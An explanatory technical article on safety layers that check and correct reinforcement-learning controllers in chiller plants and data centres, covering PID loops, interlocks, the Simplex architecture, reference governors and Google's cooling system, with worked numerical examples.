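# Safety layers that check and correct learned industrial controllers

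## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

A learned industrial controller gets its behaviour from training on data or in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a numerical score), rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Since the late 2010s, companies have let such controllers run cooling systems in data centres and commercial buildings, and parts of some chemical plants, mostly to save energy. They rarely connect a learned controller directly to the equipment. A safety layer sits between them and checks, changes or blocks commands. The proposed action is the learned controller's output, and the executed action is the command the equipment receives after the safety layer.

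How much a safety layer has to do depends on the protection that the plant's conventional control system already provides. The chiller plant of a large building has all the main parts of such a system.

### Loops and setpoints

A chiller plant makes cold water and pumps it around the building, where it cools the air through coils and comes back warmer. The chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat from this water into a second loop, the condenser water, which carries it to cooling towers outside. Engineers measure the cooling load in tons. One ton is roughly 3.5 kW (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*), so an 800-ton chiller can remove about 2,800 kW of heat.

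The basic unit of control is the loop. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its parts in a 2023 guide to industrial and building control systems. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint), and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries out the resulting command. In a chiller, the sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the machine, the setpoint might be 44°F, and the controller raises or lowers the compressor's load until the water reaches that temperature.

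Most loops use some form of PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. With e for the error (the gap between setpoint and measurement), the command u is

u = Kp · [ e + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt ]

where Kp, Ti and Td are numbers that a technician tunes. The first term pushes in proportion to the error. On its own it never quite reaches the setpoint after a disturbance. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the leftover error as Δ/(1 + K·Kp), where Δ is the size of the disturbance and K is how far the temperature moves per unit of command. In their simulated heated room K·Kp is 8, so a 3 K drop outdoors leaves the room 3/9, or 0.33 K, off target. The integral term removes the remainder by adding up the error over time. The derivative term damps fast changes, and building engineers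 mostly leave it out because heating and cooling respond slowly.

A well-known fault of the integral term is that it keeps growing if the loop stays active while its actuator has no effect. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a heating loop left on through an eight-hour night shutdown overshot by more than 6 K after restart, compared with less than 0.5 K with a standard correction. The same fault can appear when control passes between controllers. If a conventional loop keeps integrating while something else controls the valve, it will resume control with an accumulated error.

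### The rules that choose the setpoints

*Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes two levels of control. A local loop holds one setpoint by moving one or more actuators, while the supervisory level above it picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. When the building warms up, the local loops open the coil valves, warmer water returns to the chiller, the chiller works harder, more heat enters the condenser loop, and the tower fans speed up. If the running chillers still cannot hold the setpoint, the supervisory level starts another.

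In most chiller plants this level is a list of rules called the sequence of operations. *Use of specialized controls packages can unlock cooling plant equipment efficiency*, in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, gives an example for a plant with two 800-ton chillers. The chilled water setpoint varies between 44°F and 49°F with the outdoor temperature. The condenser water setpoint is 7°F above the wet-bulb temperature (the lowest temperature evaporation can reach in the current air), up to a maximum of 85°F. At a wet bulb of 70°F, the condenser water setpoint is 77°F. At 80°F it would be 87°F, so the maximum limits it to 85°F.

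Such rules are coarse. Colder condenser water requires more fan power at the towers but less compressor power at the chillers, and the best balance shifts with weather and load. Luo and colleagues found that their learned controller saved energy partly by balancing the two differently from the rules.

The rules run on a building management system, a network of controllers and software that may also handle lighting, fire and access systems. Refineries and chemical plants instead use a distributed control system, in which a supervisory controller sends setpoints to local controllers around the site.

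The sequence of operations also sets limits. In an addendum to its guideline on control sequences, ASHRAE (2021) lists those a designer should specify for a chiller plant, including each chiller's lowest chilled water setpoint, the manufacturer's minimum water flow, and an outdoor temperature, often 60°F, below which the plant stays off. Most chillers also need a minimum "lift", the difference between the temperature of the condenser water leaving the chiller and that of the chilled water it supplies. Engineers write conventional rules with these limits in mind, but for a learned controller somebody has to state them explicitly as a constraint envelope, the full set of limits within which it may act at a given time. Saving energy can bring a plant close to the minimum lift, because colder condenser water reduces both compressor power and lift.

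### Alarms, interlocks and shutdown systems

Above ordinary control sit functions that have nothing to do with efficiency. In HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive for major-hazard sites, an alarm alerts an operator that the plant has left its normal operating limits. A trip acts without the operator: when a measurement passes a setting based on the safe operating limits, it brings the equipment to a safe state, and normally a person has to reset it. An interlock prevents a control action that could start a hazard, whether the command comes from a person or from the control system. Everyday usage is looser, and engineers often say "interlock" for fixed logic that either blocks an operation or trips a machine. A flow switch that stops a chiller when too little water passes through it is one. (ASHRAE notes that many manufacturers allow owners to bypass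 the switch on the condenser side.)

Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, with sensors, logic and final actuators whose only purpose is to bring the process to a safe state. According to NIST, this system is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one does not disable the other.

A safety layer is still useful when a plant has this protection. HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at one in ten, and the best case at one in a hundred. At the typical rate, an operator would mishandle about one alarm a century if ordinary control caused one alarm every ten years, but about one a year if a learned controller caused ten alarms a year. Trips can be far more reliable than people, but their failures also increase with the number of times they are needed, and each trip interrupts production. HSE therefore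 asks designers to consider how often failures of the ordinary control system would require the protective system to act.

Protection layers can also be switched off when they are needed. *Process Safety Beacon*, a bulletin of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an accident at a plant with several such layers. The pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because of leaks. Staff routinely bypassed safeguards to keep production going, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. Anyone who relies on the lower layers to catch a learned controller's mistakes has to check that those layers are on.

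### Two places for a learned controller

A learned controller can choose setpoints and leave the existing loops to meet them, or it can replace those loops and move valves, dampers and motors directly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe controllers that only retune PID loops, and hybrids that combine learning with model-based optimisation. But the most important distinction for safety is whether the controller chooses setpoints or moves the equipment directly.

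A learned controller that chooses setpoints leaves more protection in place than one that moves valves directly. In the two facilities where Luo and colleagues ran their controller, it chose setpoints every five minutes. The building management system checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment, and the local loops made the faster adjustments. If the connection to such a controller fails, the last setpoint can stay in place while the loops keep correcting for changes in load. If a controller that moves valves directly stops sending commands, the valve stays where it was and the temperature drifts. But local loops do not protect against a bad setpoint. A loop will hold chilled water at 52°F as steadily as at 44°F, even if 52°F is too warm to cool the building.

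When a learned controller commands the actuators directly, the designer has to rebuild some of the protection this removes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues conclude that such designs keep a constraint layer between the learned controller and the actuators. They review one air-handling unit, tested only in simulation, whose learned controller trains on temperature alone. Fixed logic overrides any action that would drive carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

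### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step the controller receives the state, a description of the plant, and outputs an action. It then gets a reward, a single number. In the work of Luo and colleagues, the state is 50 values, such as temperatures, flows and whether machines are on. The action is a set of 12 setpoints and equipment choices, and the reward is the negative of the energy used in that step. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The value function Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, so a controller with good estimates can pick the action with the highest value. Estimating returns well requires varied data,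 so the controller has to explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one with the best estimate. Luo and colleagues had it explore in 5% of steps, about 14 a day.

### Limits on commands and limits on the plant

An action constraint limits the command itself, as in "The setpoint of this chiller must not exceed 42°F", so software can check it before sending the command. A state constraint limits what the plant does next, as in "This sensor must not read above 45°F over the coming period". Checking it requires a prediction, because the result depends on the weather, the load and earlier actions that are still taking effect. Luo and colleagues, who give both examples, could guarantee the action constraints, but the state constraints only to the extent that their prediction model was correct.

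Checking only the next control step is not always enough to keep a plant within its limits. Suppose chilled water must stay at or below 45°F. It warms by 0.5°F a minute while the chiller is off, the chiller takes four minutes to begin cooling after a start command, and the controller acts every five minutes. If the water is at 42°F and the controller leaves the chiller off for one more step, the water reaches 44.5°F, which is still within the limit. But even if the controller then starts the chiller immediately, the water warms another 2°F, to 46.5°F, before cooling begins, so leaving the chiller off at 42°F is unsafe.

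The safe action set contains the actions that, in the current state, keep the plant within its limits now and leave a way to keep it there later. With the chiller off, the set contains both "wait" and "start" up to 40.5°F, contains only "start" from there to 43°F, and is empty above 43°F. At 44°F with the chiller off, the plant is still within its limit, but a violation is already unavoidable. An invariant set is a set of states from which some allowed control can keep the plant inside the set forever. In this example, the invariant set includes the chiller-off states up to 43°F and the chiller-running states up to 45°F, provided the running chiller can remove heat faster than the load adds it.

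Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use these ideas to guarantee safety. Their check accepts an action only if every state it could lead to is within limits and has at least one further acceptable action. By induction, a plant that starts in such a state always has a safe next action. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The proof is about a model, so it applies to the plant only if the model covers everything the plant can do. For example, if a hot afternoon makes the water warm by 0.75°F a minute, the last safe temperature for a start drops from 43°F to 42°F, and a check that still uses 43°F will accept a start that comes too late.

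### Why a penalty in the reward is not a safety layer

A simpler way to discourage violations is to subtract points for them. A typical building reward, in the form that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give, is

r = −( wE · c · P · Δt + wC · v )

where c is the electricity price, P the power, Δt the length of the step and v the number of degrees by which rooms stray outside the comfort band. The weights wE and wC set how much each part counts.

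In a one-hour step with wE equal to 1, letting a large zone run 1°F too warm might save 60 kWh, or 9 dollars at 15 cents per kWh. With a penalty of 5 dollars per degree, the controller gets a higher reward by breaking the limit. With a penalty of 10 dollars, it gets a lower reward, until the afternoon tariff doubles and the saving rises to 18 dollars. A controller that maximises the reward will break the limit whenever the saving is larger than the penalty. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for their buildings.

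A large enough penalty could outweigh any gain from breaking a limit, but the controller receives it only after acting. A controller that learns by trial and error therefore usually has to break a limit, perhaps many times, before its value function reflects the penalty, and on running equipment those violations are real. Training in simulation avoids violations on the plant, but it relies on the simulator being accurate near the limits. Krasowski and colleagues also point to evidence that trained policies struggle in states unlike those they trained on. A safety layer acts before each command reaches the equipment, from the first day of training.

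### What a safety layer can do

A safety layer can mask unsafe actions, removing them before the learned controller chooses. It can project an unsafe proposed action, changing it to the nearest action in the safe action set by some measure of distance. It can replace the unsafe action with one from another source, such as a random pick from the safe action set or the output of a conventional controller. Or it can hand control back to the fallback controller, the conventional logic that ran the plant before. In the buildings of Luo and colleagues, this happened whenever the learned controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerable amount, and staff at Trane, the building-controls supplier, then had to switch the learned controller on again by hand.

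## Fallback controllers and setpoint filters before machine learning, 1990s to 2010s

Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture and the reference governor in the 1990s. Simplex lets an untrusted controller run the plant until its next action could leave a fallback controller unable to keep the plant within its limits, then switches to the fallback. The reference governor leaves the existing control loop unchanged and restricts how far its setpoint may move. Neither design depends on how the proposed action or setpoint was chosen, so both also work with a learned controller.

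### The Simplex architecture

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to change control software without stopping production. Their paper, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describes a research department that improved a process on a pilot plant but never got the change into the factory. The technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down, costing thousands of dollars.

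Having several computers vote, the usual protection against computer faults, does not help when engineers upgrade the software. If they upgrade one of three computers, the other two outvote it, however good the new software is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third.

The Simplex architecture uses two controllers. A complex controller normally runs the plant, while a fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module checks each command from the complex controller and switches to the fallback if the command could put the plant in a state from which the fallback cannot recover. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) presented the design in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* as a way to improve control software while the system runs.

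Sha gave the general argument in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Foo summarises in a set of slides with the same title. In the paper's model, a program's reliability R falls with its complexity C and rises with the effort E spent on it. With the other constants set to 1, R = e^(−C/E), so a program with C = 1 and E = 10 has a reliability of 0.905. If three teams split that effort to write separate versions and the system takes the majority result, each version has a reliability of only 0.741 and the majority is right with probability 0.833. Spending half the original effort on a core one-tenth as complex gives that core a reliability of 0.98. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why Sha put the effort into a small fallback and tolerated faults in the complex controller.

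The decision module only needs to know that the fallback can still handle the state after a command. It does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, and Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this may be impossible for a complex controller.

### Computing the recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on. It is smaller than the set of states within the limits. Foo's slides compare switching at the physical limit to braking just before the car hits the wall.

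Take a plant with one state variable x that tends to run away from zero:

x(k+1) = 1.1·x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1 and a physical limit of x = 12

At x = 10, the strongest corrective action gives 11 − 1 = 10, so the plant stays where it is. Above 10, no action can bring it back. If the plant starts at 10.5, even with full corrective effort, its measurements stay within the limit of 12 for 14 steps and exceed it on the 15th.

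To keep the next state at or below 10, an action must satisfy u ≤ 10 − 1.1x. The decision module must therefore reject an action of +1 once x exceeds 9/1.1, or about 8.18, which is almost a third below the physical limit. It must reject an action of 0 when x is above 9.09, and at x = 10 it can accept only −1.

This check simulates one step of a model, which is one of three methods that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. If the model is uncertain, the decision module can compute all the states the plant might reach in one step. A cruder method, common according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change in the state possible in one step. In the example, that change is 2, so the fallback would take over at x = 8, even if the complex controller had just proposed −1.

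The boundary of 10 assumes a fallback that uses the actuator's full strength. Most plants have many state variables and the fallback is often linear, u = −Kx, so engineers compute the region with a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the state that is positive away from the setpoint and falls at every step under the fallback. If V starts below some value it stays below it, so the states with V below that value form an invariant set. For a plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with a single actuator, the usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, and the region xᵀPx ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid. The matrix P has to meet these conditions:

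- (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK) − P is negative definite, so V falls at every step.
- K·P⁻¹·Kᵀ ≤ u_max², so the fallback never needs more than the actuator can deliver.
- aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1 for every plant limit of the form aᵀx ≤ 1, so the ellipsoid lies within the limits.

Software for linear matrix inequalities, a type of optimisation problem, then finds the largest such ellipsoid.

With one state variable the ellipsoid is just an interval around zero. The actuator condition becomes |Kx| ≤ 1, so the region extends to 1/K on either side:

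| Fallback | Next state | Region extends to | Steps to halve x |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −0.5x | 0.6x | 2 | 2 |
| u = −0.2x | 0.9x | 5 | 7 |
| u = −0.11x | 0.99x | 9.09 | 69 |

A gentle fallback lets the complex controller operate in a larger region but takes far longer to recover. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing design methods set no deadline for recovery, and they design fallbacks that account for both the deadline and the size of the region.

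The ellipsoid can also be much too cautious. If the actuator stays at −1 whenever u = −0.5x would require more, the first fallback in the table recovers from any positive state below 10, but the calculation certifies it only up to 2. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* reduces this caution by also calculating, while the system runs, which states the plant could reach. This more than doubled the verified region for an inverted pendulum with a limited actuator, and the calculation ran on small embedded processors. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so the fallback can be a controller that is hard to verify.

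As in the chiller example, an error in the model moves the point of no return. If x really grows by 12% a step instead of 10%, that point drops from 10 to 8.33. If wear instead cuts the actuator's strength from 1 to 0.8, it drops to 8. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that the original design may fail after such a physical fault, and they propose a version that also handles changes in the plant. According to Foo's slides, chemical processes typically have no precise model, so engineers might have to find the recoverable region by experiment.

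If the decision module and the fallback share a processor with the complex controller, an operating system crash can stop all three. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) address this in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* by designing hardware and software together, so that the protection also covers faults below the application software.

### Returning control to the complex controller

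According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. The plant therefore loses any further benefit from the better controller after one bad proposal. But returning control too early causes other problems.

Suppose the complex controller in the example always proposes +1 and gets control back as soon as its proposal passes the check. At x = 8 the proposal passes and the plant moves to 9.8. The fallback, at full effort, needs 24 steps to bring x below 8.18, where the proposal passes again. The complex controller then acts for one step and sends the plant back up. A small measurement error near the threshold could also make control alternate at almost every step.

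The standard remedy is hysteresis, a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) returns control only when V(x) ≤ α·c, where c marks the edge of the fallback's region and α is the hysteresis ratio. With V = x², c = 100 and α = 0.25, the complex controller gets control back at x = 5. Another remedy is a minimum dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the fallback in control until the plant has had time to settle, because switching quickly between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if it is stable under each one alone.

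Neither remedy corrects a controller that keeps making the same mistake. If the controller that always proposes +1 regained control at about x = 5, it would act for three steps before the fallback took over again. Phan and colleagues propose simulating the learned controller and the plant for T steps, and returning control only if no switch to the fallback would occur during those steps. With T = 10, this controller would never regain control, because its eighth action fails the check even when it starts from x = 0. Their simpler alternative returns control once the state is far enough from the switching boundary. They also retrain the learned controller in shadow mode while the fallback runs the plant, logging the controller's proposals and simulating their effects without executing them.

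Phan and colleagues stress that the return rule affects performance and not safety, since the decision module still checks every action. That holds only if the check is right. If a switch happened because the model was wrong, an automatic return exposes the plant to the same error again. The manual restart in the buildings that Luo and colleagues describe was slower, but it gave someone a chance to find out what had gone wrong.

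### Handing over without a jolt

A handover can also make the equipment jump. Suppose a valve is 60% open when a conventional loop takes over, and the loop's proportional term contributes 10%. If its integral term still holds 80% from earlier, the valve moves to 90% at once. Bumpless transfer avoids this by setting the integral term to 50% just before the handover, so the loop's first command matches the valve's position. The loop then corrects the remaining error at its normal speed.

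In 1995, Sha and colleagues described a similar procedure for new software. The new unit computed commands from live data, and the system monitored these commands without using them. The system switched the old unit off and the new one on only after the new unit's output had settled.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mixes the two controllers' commands in changing proportions instead of switching abruptly. The handover is smoother, but a mixture can be unsafe where the fallback alone is safe. At x = 9.8 in the example, mixing +1 from the complex controller equally with −1 from the fallback gives 0, and the plant moves to 10.78, beyond recovery. A gradual handover to the fallback must therefore start earlier than an abrupt one, or the decision module must check the mixed command. The same applies to bumpless transfer, because a fallback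 that starts from the old valve position may lose the time steps it needs to recover.

### Reference governors

A reference governor sits between whatever chooses the setpoint and the loop that follows it. At each step it receives a requested setpoint r and sends the loop a setpoint v:

v(k+1) = v(k) + κ·(r(k) − v(k)), with the largest κ between 0 and 1 that keeps the plant within its constraints

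The request passes unchanged when κ = 1, and the old setpoint stays in place when κ = 0. *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints* (Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky, 2016) defines the test for κ using a set of setpoint-state pairs. A pair belongs to the set if the loop, starting from that state, would never break a constraint while the setpoint was held constant forever. In practice, designers shrink the set slightly so the plant settles a small margin inside its limits.

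This set is invariant, meaning that if the current pair is in it and the setpoint does not change, the next pair is in it too. The governor can therefore always keep the old setpoint safely, provided it starts with a safe one. Researchers abandoned an earlier version, which scaled the request directly (v = κ·r), because it could oscillate.

In the plant from the Simplex example, an ordinary loop u = −0.5x + 0.4v brings x to the setpoint v. The actuator stays within its range forever if |0.4v − 0.5x| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 10, and a 1% margin lowers the second bound to 9.9. If x = 0 and the requested setpoint jumps from 0 to 8, the governor at first allows only v = 2.5, so κ is 2.5/8, or about 0.31. As x rises, the governor sends 3.75, 5.13 and 6.64 over the next three steps, then the full 8 at the fifth.

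A request of 11 is below the physical limit of 12, but holding x there would take an action of −1.1. Without a governor, the loop drives x past 10, the actuator reaches its limit, and x keeps rising past 12. The governor prevents this by stopping the setpoint at 9.9.

Such a filter suits a plant whose learned controller sends setpoints, because it requires only a model of the plant with its existing loops, not a model of the learned controller. The plant with its loops is usually more predictable than the plant alone. Engineers can also keep the loops they have already tuned, an advantage that Garone and colleagues mention for existing controllers in general. The calculation is small. *Reference Governors and Maximal Output Admissible Sets for Linear Periodic Systems* (2018) explains that each constraint reduces to a simple inequality in κ, so software can check each one and keep the largest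 κ that satisfies them all.

With several setpoints, a single κ limits all of them when one reaches a constraint. Suppose a learned controller's output would raise one setpoint by 4 degrees and another by 2, but the first can safely rise by only 1. Then κ is 0.25, and the second setpoint rises by only half a degree. A command governor instead computes the safe setpoints nearest to the controller's output, a form of projection. If the two setpoints do not affect each other, it raises the first by 1 degree and the second by the full 2, but it has to solve a larger optimisation problem at each step.

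Changes in load are a greater difficulty in cooling plants. If a disturbance adds 0.1 to x at every step of the example, the highest level the actuator can hold falls from 10 to 9, and the old setpoint of 9.9 is no longer safe. The designer has to allow for such disturbances in advance, so the governor restricts the setpoint more than necessary on days when they do not occur. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024) aims to reduce this excess restriction. Its proof covers disturbances within known bounds and system states that the governor can only estimate. Equipment choices are also difficult because a governor can move a temperature setpoint part of the way, but a chiller cannot be partly started.

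### Use in industry

The best-known industrial example of the Simplex idea is the Boeing 777, in service since 1995. According to Sha, its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been flying for over 25 years by 2008. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one is stable. In the thesis *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) checked the decision logic for an industrial case study and generated a hardware design from it. The thesis's keywords include the machinery maker John Deere.

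Crenshaw's dissertation *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), supervised by Sha, reports that developers found Simplex difficult to use because it was unclear which problems it solved and how to describe a design well enough to analyse it early. Crenshaw's prototype ran in a laboratory with model cars.

Reference governors have a longer list of proposed applications, many of them in vehicles. *Reference and Command Governors* (Kolmanovsky, Garone and Di Cairano, 2014) covers these applications. For process plants and buildings, *MPC-Based Reference Governors* (Klaučo and Kvasnica, 2019) gives design procedures for governors above PID loops and above relay controllers, which switch equipment on and off like a thermostat. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) applies a governor to pressure limits in hydrogen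 production. These publications are mostly designs and case studies, with little information on how a governor performs over years of operation, as sensors drift and staff change the limits.

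## Google's move from advice to direct control of cooling, 2016 to 2018

In August 2018 Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres. In *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, said that to the best of the company's knowledge it was the first autonomous industrial control system on that scale. For the previous two years the software had only made recommendations, which operators vetted and applied by hand. The operators had in effect been the safety layer, so Google needed other ways to stop bad commands once the software sent them directly.

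### Advice that took too much work

Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, traced the work to a side project by Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data centre team. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described the recommendation system. They had trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overhead add 12% to the computers' energy use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The software did not yet control anything, but it already used these predictions to simulate its recommendations and check that they would keep the data centre within its operating constraints.

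In a live test, the PUE dropped when staff turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which implies that cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 1.102. Some later accounts, such as Data Centre Magazine (2026), wrongly report a 15% improvement in overall PUE. That would lower 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a PUE cannot be lower than 1.

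Operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines can save energy. But they told the developers that applying the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) trace direct control to this request. The resulting system acts every five minutes, so an operator approving each set of actions would have had to check 96 sets in an eight-hour shift.

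Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, said in 2018 that managers trusted the recommendation system and had few concerns about giving the software more control. But unlike a recommendation, which had no effect if an operator overlooked it, a command would go ahead unless something stopped it.

### One five-minute cycle

At the start of each cycle, the system sends a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predict future energy use and temperature for different combinations of actions. Gamble and Gao put the number of possible actions in the billions. Just 12 settings with six possible values each would give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations.

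Gamble and Gao publish no formulas, but the choice they describe amounts to this:

minimise Ê(s, a), subject to T̂(s, a) ≤ T_max, c(s, a) ≥ c_min, and a within the cloud's list of limits

Here s stands for the sensor readings and a for a combination of actions. Ê is the predicted energy use, T̂ is the predicted temperature, and c is the software's confidence that the action is good. The cloud sends the selected action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out. The cycle repeats every five minutes with new readings, which limits how long a wrong prediction can go uncorrected.

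### Screening the proposed action

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The first to act is uncertainty estimation, which removes every action for which the software's confidence is low. This form of masking matters because a search over billions of predictions tends to find overly optimistic ones.

Gamble and Gao do not explain how they measure confidence, but a common method is to compare the predictions of several networks. Suppose five networks predict that a plant will use between 498 and 502 kW at a familiar condenser water setpoint, with an average of 500. For an untried setpoint, they predict 380, 410, 430, 520 and 560 kW, with an average of 460. A controller that used only the averages would choose the untried setpoint, but the confidence check would reject it because the predictions are so far apart. The check cannot catch an error that all the networks share. If a sensor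 has read 3°F too low for months, networks trained on its readings will give similar predictions that are all wrong.

The next mechanism is two-layer verification. Software in the cloud checks actions against safety constraints set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system checks the command again when it arrives. The second check can catch errors caused by a fault in the cloud software, corruption in transit, or a recent change to a limit. For example, if staff take a pump out of service and lower the local flow limit, the local system will reject a command that exceeds the new limit, even if nobody has updated the constraints in the cloud.

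A bad command gets past both checks if neither list contains the limit it breaks. Google's operators defined the cloud list and also controlled the local boundaries, so the same people may well have worked on both. If each list had a 1 in 100 chance of lacking a given necessary limit, and the omissions were independent, both would lack it 1 time in 10,000. If half of all omissions came from something none of the operators knew, both would lack it about 1 time in 200. Both checks can also fail if their lists share a wrong number from the same equipment manual, or if they rely on the same faulty sensor.

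Operators are most likely to leave a limit off the list where the learned controller does something the old rules never did. Gao told Trellis, in *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, that the software had suggested reducing the flow of cooling water where conventional practice was to increase it. Chillers need a minimum flow, but a plant whose rules always increase the flow rarely comes near that minimum, so an operator writing the list from experience could easily leave it out.

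The cloud predicts temperatures, but Gamble and Gao do not say whether the local control system predicts anything. If it only compares commands with fixed limits, it could allow a command that overheats the servers an hour later, and only the cloud's neural networks could stop that command in advance.

### Watching the plant and handing back control

Continuous monitoring checks whether the plant stays within its safety constraints while the learned controller runs it. It can catch problems that were not predicted, such as a pump failure or weather unlike any in the training data. Google also keeps the cloud and the data centre in constant communication, because a lost connection could otherwise go unnoticed.

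If the learned controller violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, which they do not define. Simplex switches earlier, while the fallback can still keep the plant within its limits. Because Google's system switches only after a violation, operators have to set the constraints some distance inside the real limits. In the earlier chiller example, where the water warms another 2°F before cooling begins, the constraint would have to be at least 2°F below the harmful temperature. If the system took readings only every five minutes, the margin would have to be 4.5°F.

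If the learned controller or the cloud fails, the site's existing rules and heuristics take over and keep the plant under control. Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes in the equipment during this failover, as bumpless transfer does for an ordinary loop. But the rules have to start from whatever state the learned controller left the plant in. Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, said the software learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal. If that was condenser water, the rules could take over a plant with less lift than they normally maintain.

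An operator can also end AI control at any time, and a human command overrides the software's. This covers problems that are not on any list or measured by any sensor, provided that somebody notices them. Data centre managers can see how confident the software is in its next changes, which helps them decide when to step in. This doesn't help when the networks share an error, because confidence is then high even though the prediction is wrong.

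Gamble and Gao report that the system was operating "safely and dependably" in several data centres. They give no numbers for rejected commands, failovers or overrides, so outsiders cannot tell how often any of the eight mechanisms was needed.

### The constraint envelope and the savings

Gamble and Gao restricted the controller to a narrower operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to widen that range as the technology matured.

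Such limits can increase the power a plant uses. Suppose a plant uses 400 + 2·(T − 68)² kW, where T is the condenser water temperature in °F, and operators allow nothing below 72°F. The controller settles at 72°F and uses 432 kW. Lowering the limit to 70°F saves 24 kW, but lowering it again to 68°F saves only 8 kW more. Each further widening of the allowed range saves less and moves the plant closer to its physical limits.

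The power needed for each ton of cooling was at first 12% lower than before AI control, and around 30% lower after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the greater improvement to more data. Their graph shows the number of training examples growing from about 12 million to over 80 million between September 2017 and July 2018.

The data may well have helped, but the graph doesn't separate their effect from other changes over the same months. The performance curve is a trailing twelve-month figure for a system that had been in place for "only a matter of months", so the mix of seasons behind it was probably changing, and Fuenffinger's example suggests that winter offered extra savings. Google may also have added data centres during the period, or operators may have relaxed some limits, although the plan to expand the limits suggests that most of the widening was still to come. Gamble and Gao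 don't publish any measure of these limits, such as the permitted range of each setpoint or how often the controller chose a value exactly on a limit. Without one, nobody outside Google can tell how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from wider limits.

The 30% saving is lower than the 40% of 2016, as expected with tighter boundaries. However, the earlier figure is for cooling energy in a test at one data centre, while the later one is for energy per ton at several data centres over months. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still treats the 2016 result as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings elsewhere. Jonathan Koomey, an expert on data centre energy, put cooling at around 10% of a data centre's energy use in 2018, so a 30% saving on cooling would cut the total by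 about 3%.

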